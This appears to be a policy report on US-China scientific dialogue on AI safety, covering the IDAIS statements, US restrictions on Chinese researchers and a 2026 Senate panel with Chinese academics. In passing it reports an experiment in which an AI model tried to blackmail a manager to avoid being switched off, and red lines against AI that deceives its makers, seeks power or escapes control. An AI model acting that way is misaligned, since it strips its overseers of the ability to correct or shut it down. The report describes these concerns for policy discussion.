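The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), founded by Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings, and each one ends with a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text of the fifth statement.

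| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | AI that escapes human control | Coordinated research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Risks that no country can manage alone | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on safety and verification |
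| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens | Legal thresholds for testing and delaying models, shared warnings of threats, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The scientists wrote in 2023 that AI "may pose an existential risk", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. By 2026 they focused mainly on misuse and mentioned loss of control only as a later danger. The change may be partly tactical, because governments find misuse easiest to discuss, but the evidence on hacking had also become much stronger. The London statement predicts that attackers with minimal capacity will have some state-level hacking abilities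 by April 2027.

Some signatories work for companies to which the proposed rules would apply. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a research chief at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

### Singapore and the international report

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as scientists from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), leaves out policy, which made agreement easier.

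*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a Chinese ministry. British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes also took part, but the list includes no US government body. All the contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

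The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a more official origin, since the governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote it had the final say on its content. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a critical commentary, says that China backed this edition and the United States refused to.

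In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the most radical text, a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and the American conservative Steve Bannon. Their number and variety show that the idea has wide appeal, but the statement does not explain how anyone would enforce a ban.

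### Think tanks and companies

The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua University have discussed military AI since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, led the Chinese side. According to the Financial Times, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the White House and the Chinese government.

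In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, two Tsinghua institutes and Concordia AI held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* says the workshop took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak candidly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to trace an idea from a workshop to a government.

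### Did the meetings influence governments?

The clearest connection is on the Chinese side. In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s and later took part in international meetings, including Bletchley. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and all three have signed IDAIS statements. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI, an official of China's state planning agency said the founders had acted "with the support of the government".

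Chinese scientists who meet Western colleagues have also helped build an association that Beijing supports. That is a form of influence, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed any Chinese rule. Carnegie also stresses the association's domestic purposes, which include development as well as safety.

IDAIS says that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines in 2024, but its own account is the only evidence, and officials are usually polite to famous visitors. Hinton's meeting in July 2025 with Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai and a Politburo member, is better documented. The official summary mentions safety in general terms, without identifying the dangers they discussed.

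The order of events is weak evidence that these meetings influenced policy. Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control six months after the Beijing dialogue, and the US and Chinese governments announced an incident channel 14 months after the Shanghai workshop, but both ideas were already widespread. The Chinese government also has its own advisers. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI able to improve itself could escape human control. He is not listed as a signatory of any of the first four IDAIS statements.

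Chinese leaders may also mean something different by the same words. It is unclear whether Xi's warning about loss of control refers to AI with aims of its own, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. An essay in the Party's main theory journal around the same time suggested a broader meaning that included preserving human judgement.

There is less evidence of influence in Washington. For the Geneva talks, the evidence shows only that the White House knew about them. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence resembles the 2025 statement, but Sanders had other sources for the idea, and Congress has not passed the bill.

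### What can rivals safely share?

The *Singapore Consensus* describes some safety work as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that a developer would benefit from sharing it even with a competitor. Boeing and Airbus share safety information in this way, since neither gains much of an advantage from it and a crash hurts both. The suggested areas are:

- thresholds that define when a model has become too dangerous
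- some methods for verifying claims about AI
- standards for managing risk
- some tests of dangerous abilities, and warnings when a new model turns out to be useful to criminals

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival country more than one's own, reveal unrelated secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw. They consider verification research and written standards less risky than shared tests and shared computing infrastructure. Standards mostly record what both sides already know, while software for running safety experiments can usually run other experiments too.

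Critics object that safety research can also make AI more capable, as it did when chatbot makers adopted training on people's ratings. The *Singapore Consensus* itself warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. But a tester who doesn't use such methods may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless, so the most useful tests are also among the riskiest to share. Even joint work on verification carries risk, because a country that helped to design a monitoring device could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that risk by developing such devices in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

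The level of detail scientists share probably matters more than the topic. Two countries can agree that no model should help a novice make a pathogen, without exchanging the questions and answers that reveal whether a model does. Sharing may also be worthwhile even if some sensitive information leaks. If an American method made it harder to strip the safeguards from Chinese open-weight models, Americans would benefit too, because terrorists can download those models.

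These are expert judgements, and nobody seems to have measured how much capability leaks through joint safety research. The experts also have a stake in the question and are not fully independent of one another. Siddiqui works for the organisation that runs IDAIS, and the *Singapore Consensus* cites his paper with Bucknall as its source for the idea of mutual interest.

### American limits: the Wolf Amendment

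In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added a clause to a spending law that stopped the space agency NASA and the White House science office from funding bilateral cooperation with China. Congress has kept renewing it. The agencies can still fund a project if they certify to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that it would not transfer sensitive technology or involve Chinese officials linked to human rights abuses. NASA did this in 2023 to let American scientists apply to study Moon rocks collected by a Chinese spacecraft.

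The amendment has little direct effect on AI research. It doesn't cover multilateral meetings or most university work, though it would complicate a joint project for the White House science office. It has a wider effect because officials apply it cautiously. In 2013 NASA officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference in California, then reversed the decision after American scientists threatened a boycott and NASA's head said the law did not require the agency to exclude them.

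The main official agreement on scientific cooperation also allows little work on AI. When the United States and China renewed it in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic spying and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases against 148 people, almost 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still pending.

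Some of the cases were serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. A month later Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was found guilty of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He has since taken a post in Shenzhen.

Other prosecutions of scientists with ties to China failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by hiding a link to a Beijing university that would have brought his grant under the Wolf Amendment. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021, after an FBI agent admitted at trial that he had used false information against him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

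The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression of the department.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who replied, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, but Xie and colleagues also found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Better funding in China and the pandemic probably also contributed to the rise.

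A 2024 study of more than 113,000 American scientists, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The comparison accounts for changes that affected everyone with foreign partners, but the study covers medicine and biology, not AI.

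Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the US seem to have stayed. Of 100 top Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and a colleague. High pay may have kept them there despite any discomfort, and the figure excludes students who never came.

### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which do both secret weapons work and open science. In November 2025 Trump gave them the lead in the "Genesis Mission", a programme to use AI to speed up research. Two months later, 11 Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar all Chinese nationals from the laboratories' sites, information and technology.

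*Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, says that the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. The senators argue that this is more than the department's counterintelligence staff can vet, that China hides people's links to the Party, and that Beijing can force even innocent scientists to hand over what they have learned. More staff could solve the first problem, but no background check could solve the last, because any Chinese citizen could be forced to do this, whatever that person has done.

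Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June, citing about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment in fiscal 2025 (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026). They also reported more than 5,000 instances of physical or remote access to shared research facilities. The senators didn't say how many people worked on AI or how far the categories overlap. Judging by the employment figure, a ban would force the laboratories to replace roughly 2,000 staff.

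Congress had already restricted access to the nuclear weapons laboratories from April 2025, with some exceptions, so the dispute is mainly about open research. Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton introduced a broader bill in March 2025. In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), Lee's office blames Democrats on the energy committee for blocking it. In August 2026 lawmakers drafted another bill, which would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ: в США предложили запретить доступ граждан России к нацлабораториям* (2026). The energy secretary could make exceptions with the agreement of counterintelligence officials and 30 days' notice, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported. Both Russian outlets were relaying a report in the Washington Free Beacon.

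Other proposals would have extended restrictions beyond the laboratories. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Later that year the House voted to deny federal science grants to researchers with certain Chinese partners, but Congress dropped the measure from the final defence law after universities objected.

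Companies impose limits too. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025. These policies protect trade secrets and make misuse harder, but they also make it hard for Chinese safety researchers to study the most capable American models, while Americans can download most leading Chinese models and study their internal workings.

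### How good is the evidence of spying?

Companies have strong reason to worry about the theft of AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with companies in China.

The evidence about the laboratories concerns people more than stolen documents. Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went on to do research in China between 1987 and 2021, some of it on weapons. They took valuable knowledge with them, but that isn't in itself theft, and much of what they knew was probably unclassified. A House investigation also found more than 4,000 papers that US-funded researchers had written with Chinese institutions, according to an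 ANI report in The Tribune (2026). Anyone can read a published paper, so the more important question is what the researchers learned from each other but didn't publish.

None of these examples involved a dialogue on AI safety. Ding had the access of a trusted employee, which a professor at a three-day conference does not have. The case for strict security inside laboratories is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping scientists from meeting.

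The Asian American Scholar Forum (2026), an advocacy group, argues that overly broad investigations drive talent away and don't make anyone safer. Research on departures and productivity supports the first claim better than the second, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many thefts the investigations deterred.

### Chinese limits

Beijing also restricts its scientists' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by Washington as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in 2018. Other reports said that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Academics at state universities usually need their employer's permission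 to go abroad, so a refusal may never become public. The rules do not stop all contact, since Yao and Zhang were both in London in April 2026.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. The American senators read this as a duty to obey Chinese spies on demand anywhere in the world, which goes beyond the text, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. But a scientist could hardly rely on a Chinese court to uphold a refusal, and officials can also put pressure on relatives, with or without such a law.

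Two other laws probably affect conversations more. In 2023 China widened its definition of spying to include passing on documents or data related to national security, and left that phrase vague. A revised secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, restricts foreign travel for people who handle state secrets, even for a time after they leave their jobs. A scientist who describes an accident at a Chinese laboratory cannot be sure whether it will later be treated as a secret.

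Most of the Chinese institutions in these dialogues belong to the state or depend on it. Tsinghua is a public university with a Party committee, the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a government body, and local and national authorities support Shanghai AI Laboratory. These ties limit the scientists' independence, but they also make the scientists worth talking to, since Soviet scientists in the Cold War mattered most when they could reach the leadership.

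### How freely can a Chinese scientist speak?

Chinese scientists can evidently say a good deal about AI. They have warned of human extinction, and Yao signed the call for a ban on superintelligence although Beijing rejects even a slowdown. He and Zhang also signed the London statement, which says that delaying a risky release is particularly important for open-weight models. Such delays would mainly burden Chinese companies, and Xi promotes open-source AI.

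Chinese scientists are much less free to discuss military AI or to criticise Xi Jinping in public, so their silence about an accident in China is not evidence that none has happened. When they support a central role for the UN or attack chip controls, they may well mean it, but they would probably say the same if they didn't. Statements that depart from the official line are better evidence of their own views.

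American scientists can contradict their government openly, and many do so over AI. Their Chinese-born colleagues in the United States have the same legal right, and often know both languages and both research communities. But they have more reason to avoid meetings between American and Chinese scientists, because American investigators may ask about their Chinese contacts and Chinese officials can pressure their families.

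## Why did two Chinese scientists at a Capitol event cause a backlash?

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether AI could destroy humanity. Two of his four guests were Chinese academics who advise their government on AI. Before the discussion began, the Treasury secretary attacked the invitation and the chair of the House Intelligence Committee called Sanders a threat to national security.

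### What the speakers said

The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two of the four guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The other two, Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from China, where it was 7 a.m. on 30 April. Responsible Statecraft reported that the audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists.

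Sanders wanted countries to work together to prevent a loss of control over AI, as they had on nuclear weapons and pandemics. He said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger.

He began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In the full transcript, which Pekingnology published, Tegmark called the real risk "a lot higher than 20%" if companies carried on without regulation. Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted, and said surveys showed that most AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. That was a slight overstatement, since the share was at most 51% in the large survey that Roussel and colleagues cite.

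Zeng also thought the warnings were justified, though he gave no number. He said that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, or a practical method for doing it. He was just as worried about people misjudging the AI they already have, which processes information without understanding it. He thought AI could escape control if people let it make their decisions or could no longer tell when to step in.

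Zeng then called it a "scientific fact" that a completely safe AI may be impossible, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. This takes their results too far. Turing showed that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program has certain properties. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more capable, doesn't depend on the mathematics.

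Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists considered such warnings justified, but in the transcript only three say so. Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had responded effectively, and Xue never gave his own estimate of the danger. Zeng said, however, that Xue had joined him and Tegmark in supporting a statement against superintelligence.

Xue spoke mostly about regulation. He said China tries to balance innovation and safety by issuing rules quickly and filling the gaps later. He also said officials and companies should identify risks together instead of playing "cat and mouse", and the government should avoid heavy punishments unless there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". Zeng added that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued joint rules on human-like chatbots, partly to protect children.

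When Sanders asked how China protected children online, Xue mentioned new rules meant to ensure that information is accurate and true. Nobody asked who decides what is true, or raised censorship or China's military AI, so a favourable account of Chinese regulation went largely unchallenged. This lack of scrutiny is a better criticism of the event than most of those made beforehand.

### Where they disagreed

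Xue's institute later described the event as "a joint warning" in which the four experts "converged on several key points" (Tsinghua University, Institute for AI International Governance, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026)). The experts issued no joint text, and they disagreed on at least two important points, according to the transcript.

One disagreement was over what superintelligence would do. Krueger compared building it to "summoning an alien species". He expected people to lose power over the future and eventually the resources they need to survive, much as people have destroyed the habitats of other animals. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed. He argued that if people learned to treat animals better, they might be able to teach AI to treat people well, and a "super altruistic" superintelligence could live alongside humanity. He objected to the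 way companies design powerful AI now, not to powerful AI itself. Krueger replied that AI could bring a very good future, but that society needed more time. Tegmark preferred building narrow, controllable AI that would cure diseases to finding out how a superintelligence would treat people.

Zeng's position fits a ban that ends once scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, but not a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposed in September.

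They also disagreed about the AI race. Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are racing each other. He described a global race to build the best safe and reliable model, and pointed out that a new invention could put other countries in the lead. He did not ask anyone to slow down, while Krueger and Tegmark believed that a dangerous race was already under way and wanted it to stop.

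Tegmark responded to the fear of China by arguing that the winner of a race to superintelligence would merely be the first to lose control of it. Neither government wants to be overthrown, so both have a reason to hold back even if they don't trust each other. Krueger blamed a lack of will, and was sure that Washington had never told Beijing that AI was out of hand and that they needed to stop it together. Neither government is publicly known to have made such an offer, though they discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024.

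Xue suggested that the two countries find "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. According to his institute's account, he proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks as well, but these proposals do not appear in the transcript.

### The objections

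Much of the criticism came before the event, so it was about the guest list and not about anything the guests had said.

- Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on X two days earlier that Tsinghua had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore. China was shutting American companies out, Harrigan argued, while Sanders wanted to "hand them a seat at the table" on American AI policy (Fox News).
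- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and warned against letting any other country set the global standard.
- Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Sanders's concerns were overstated but that he respected them. He thought Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs, but shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in those discussions.
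- Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called Sanders's approach "crazy", given China's history of spying and stealing intellectual property, according to Fox's summary of a television interview.
- The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back, though he found it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive (Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*).

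The harshest remark came from Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, who called Sanders "a threat to national security", according to Crooks and Liars (2026), a liberal blog that transcribed a clip posted on the morning of the panel. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Crawford was speaking on Fox Business and links the remark to the panel. He probably made it in an interview on "Mornings with Maria" that Fox lists as covering AI policy.

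In the passage that Crooks and Liars transcribed, however, Crawford mentioned neither the panel nor AI. He cited Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and said that Sanders "embraces Chinese communism". He made the remark as the row over the panel grew, but it is less certain that the panel was his reason.

The objections in Congress appear to have been only public statements. As chair of the Intelligence Committee, Crawford could have opened an inquiry, but nothing suggests that he did. No known account describes a hearing, subpoena, resolution or ethics complaint over the panel.

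### Were the two men speaking for Beijing?

Fox News called Xue and Zeng "Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials", and both do have links to the ministry. Xue chairs the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member. Zeng told TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking" through such committees. Both also help lead China's government-backed AI safety association. Sanders disclosed the committee posts when he introduced the two men.

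Xue and Zeng are academics who sit on an advisory committee, so calling them officials goes too far. According to Xue, the committee wrote general principles for AI, and the binding rules came later in separate laws and regulations. Xue is also a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Zeng has served on a UN advisory body on AI and helped write UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

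Advising a government does not make someone its spokesman. Nobody assumes that members of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Senator Maria Cantwell's legislation created, speak for the president. But an American adviser can resign and publicly criticize the president, while a Chinese adviser would take a far greater risk by doing the equivalent. Chairing a national committee in China also requires the authorities' trust.

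Their remarks suggest they were only partly independent of the Chinese government. Xue's statements on the AI race and on access for poorer countries were close to the official line, and Xi Jinping emphasized such access in a speech in July. Zeng supported stopping superintelligence, whereas Beijing rejects even a slowdown. He also said scientists must keep "a very independent role". A listener could therefore treat Xue's account of Chinese regulation as well informed but probably flattering, and check it against other evidence.

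Stoll's more serious charge, in the conservative Daily Wire, was that Tsinghua works with the Chinese military and has been linked to cyber-espionage, including the hacking of Alaskan networks during trade talks in 2018. If this is true, American laboratories have good reason to be careful about joint research with the university. But the panel gave nobody access to a laboratory, a model or a computer network, and viewers in any country could hear everything the Chinese guests heard. Tegmark's most striking example, an AI that tried to blackmail a manager to avoid being switched off, came from an experiment that Anthropic had already published.

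### Did the panel influence American policy?

Bessent's description of the event doesn't match the transcript. Neither Chinese guest told the United States how to regulate AI. They described Chinese rules, mostly in answer to Sanders's questions, and suggested joint work on safety. The advice for American regulators came from Tegmark, who complained that the government inspects sandwich shops more strictly than it does AI companies, and wanted those companies to meet safety standards before selling their products.

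The Washington Post's editorial said the two men had made the case for UN involvement, but that is a generous reading of their remarks. Xue listed some UN bodies among the efforts he considered fragmented and not very effective, and Zeng mentioned once briefing the Security Council. Neither proposed that the UN write rules for American companies.

No American law or regulation can be traced to the panel. Newspapers had reported a week earlier that Trump and Xi might discuss AI when they met, and Sanders mentioned this during the panel, so he could not have put AI on their agenda. His requests to the two presidents in May resembled what Xue and Zeng had suggested, but scientists from both countries had already called for red lines in 2024.

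Critics can more plausibly say that the event gave China some prestige. Xue's institute presented it as "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars" and got useful publicity from a discussion at the US Capitol. But China gained much more prestige from Xi's summit with the American president two weeks later.

Sanders made much the same comparison when reporters asked about the criticism. "If President Trump can sit down with [Chinese] President Xi", he said, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). He added that competition between the two countries did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe.

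That is a good answer to the charge that talking to Chinese citizens is disloyal. It works less well against Sobolik, who could say that a president negotiates with an adversary for the country's benefit, whereas Sanders had invited the adversary's advisers into an American debate about American rules. Whether this is harmful depends on what the guests say, and most of what these guests said was already available to Americans in their published work.

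### How data centres became part of the argument

On 25 March, five weeks before the panel, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of US AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules for AI. Sanders's office said the bill was meant to "slow down the development of AI".

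Critics soon treated the bill and the panel as parts of one plan. Fox News's article on the Chinese guests spent several paragraphs on the moratorium and noted that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had called it "idiocy" because it would give China an advantage. In May, Townhall's opinion column *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) connected Sanders's "coziness with China" to reports of foreign money behind the campaign against data centres. It cited the American Energy Institute, an advocacy group, which said that 12 organisations opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million. That figure is not evidence that anyone paid Sanders or arranged his panel.

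The following month, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate allegations that the businessman Neville Roy Singham had funded a Chinese influence campaign against American data centres (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). Trump has made a similar accusation. But many Americans dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to China, such as electricity bills and noise, so even if the campaign were proven, it would explain only part of the opposition.

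The warning about China is a serious objection to the moratorium itself. The bill would stop construction only in the United States, so Chinese companies would gain if the moratorium lasted long enough. The panel discussed the opposite approach, in which both countries accept the same precautions. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned data centres, though they had every opportunity to promote an American freeze if they had been sent to do so. But Sanders both sponsored the moratorium and hosted the panel, so it is understandable that his critics connected them. The two would have been easier to separate if his bill had depended on what China did.

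### Republicans and Democrats on talks with China

At the time of the panel, Sanders was the only prominent American politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI's dangers, according to Responsible Statecraft. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* described him as breaking with both parties, which usually talked about AI as a race.

The administration's position changed within weeks. In mid-May Bessent announced the planned AI talks with Beijing. This did not necessarily contradict his earlier objection to foreigners influencing American rules, since he would run the talks himself. He also insisted that the United States was "the undisputed leader" in AI. But after his announcement, Republicans who opposed any conversation with China about AI safety would also have had to oppose Trump.

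Two of the three senators who spoke to Semafor about these talks were open to them. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, did not oppose the talks but wanted to know the details. He thought the two most powerful countries always needed some basic relationship. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was more positive. "We need to have some dialogue there," he said, and he expected AI to threaten Chinese culture just as it might threaten American culture. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was sceptical and did not "see the path right now". Three senators are too few to represent their parties, and Lankford may have been supporting his president as much as the talks.

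Party is a poor guide partly because fear of AI and distrust of China are separate attitudes, and a politician can have both. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored bills to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, and another to ban joint AI research with Chinese institutions. In July 2025 Crawford said that AI laboratories might soon build AI that improves itself, and that the United States had to get there ahead of China (House Intelligence Committee (2025)). Sanders's September bill is meant to prevent that kind of AI. Crawford and Sanders both expect very powerful AI soon, but Crawford mainly fears that China will build it first, while Sanders fears that anyone will build it.

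Some of the best-known warnings about China are mainly about protecting American technology or opposing regulation of American companies, rather than about talks. In March, House Speaker Mike Johnson urged technology executives to keep their data centres and chips "out of the hands of America's adversaries and rivals", according to Fortune (2026). His September warning about losing to China was an argument against rushed AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Both men could support an incident channel without abandoning their arguments, but they would find it hard to accept an agreement that required new rules at home.

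Most Democrats were slow to follow Sanders. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported his call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

Sanders also tried to reach Republicans. On 16 September he was due to host a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton, who is British and Canadian, is also a foreign national, but none of the three speakers came from a Chinese institution. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that Tegmark came away believing lawmakers now took the danger more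 seriously. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines. He is an advocate, however, and interest shown at a private briefing is weaker evidence of lawmakers' support than a vote.

### The letters of September

More Democrats spoke up as Xi's visit to Washington approached. On 18 September Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, all senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio with 26 colleagues. The letter, quoted in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), asked the administration to pursue:

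- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for AI emergencies and unusual events
- measures to stop advanced AI capabilities from spreading to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on safety

The other signatories were Gabe Amo, Yassamin Ansari, Don Beyer, Greg Casar, Joaquin Castro, Jim Costa, Veronica Escobar, Jonathan Jackson, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, Ted Lieu, Sarah McBride, Jim McGovern, Grace Meng, Kweisi Mfume, Dave Min, Eleanor Holmes Norton, Johnny Olszewski, Kristen McDonald Rivet, Mary Gay Scanlon, Brad Schneider, Hillary Scholten, Brad Sherman, Greg Stanton, Dina Titus, Debbie Wasserman Schultz and George Whitesides. They range from Casar, the co-sponsor of Sanders's ban on superintelligence, to Costa, one of the party's more conservative members.

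The letter describes a "focused and practical" dialogue to prevent miscalculation and deal with dangers that neither country can manage alone, and it does not call for a pause. But its last request is for the kind of meeting Sanders held in April. The idea had been unusual in the spring, but 29 House Democrats now supported it, though no Republican signed the letter.

Cantwell and 16 other senators sent Trump their letter about common testing standards on 23 September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, who published extracts, the senators argued that whatever guardrails the two countries developed would become a standard for the rest of the world. Bessent had said in April that no country except the United States should set that standard.

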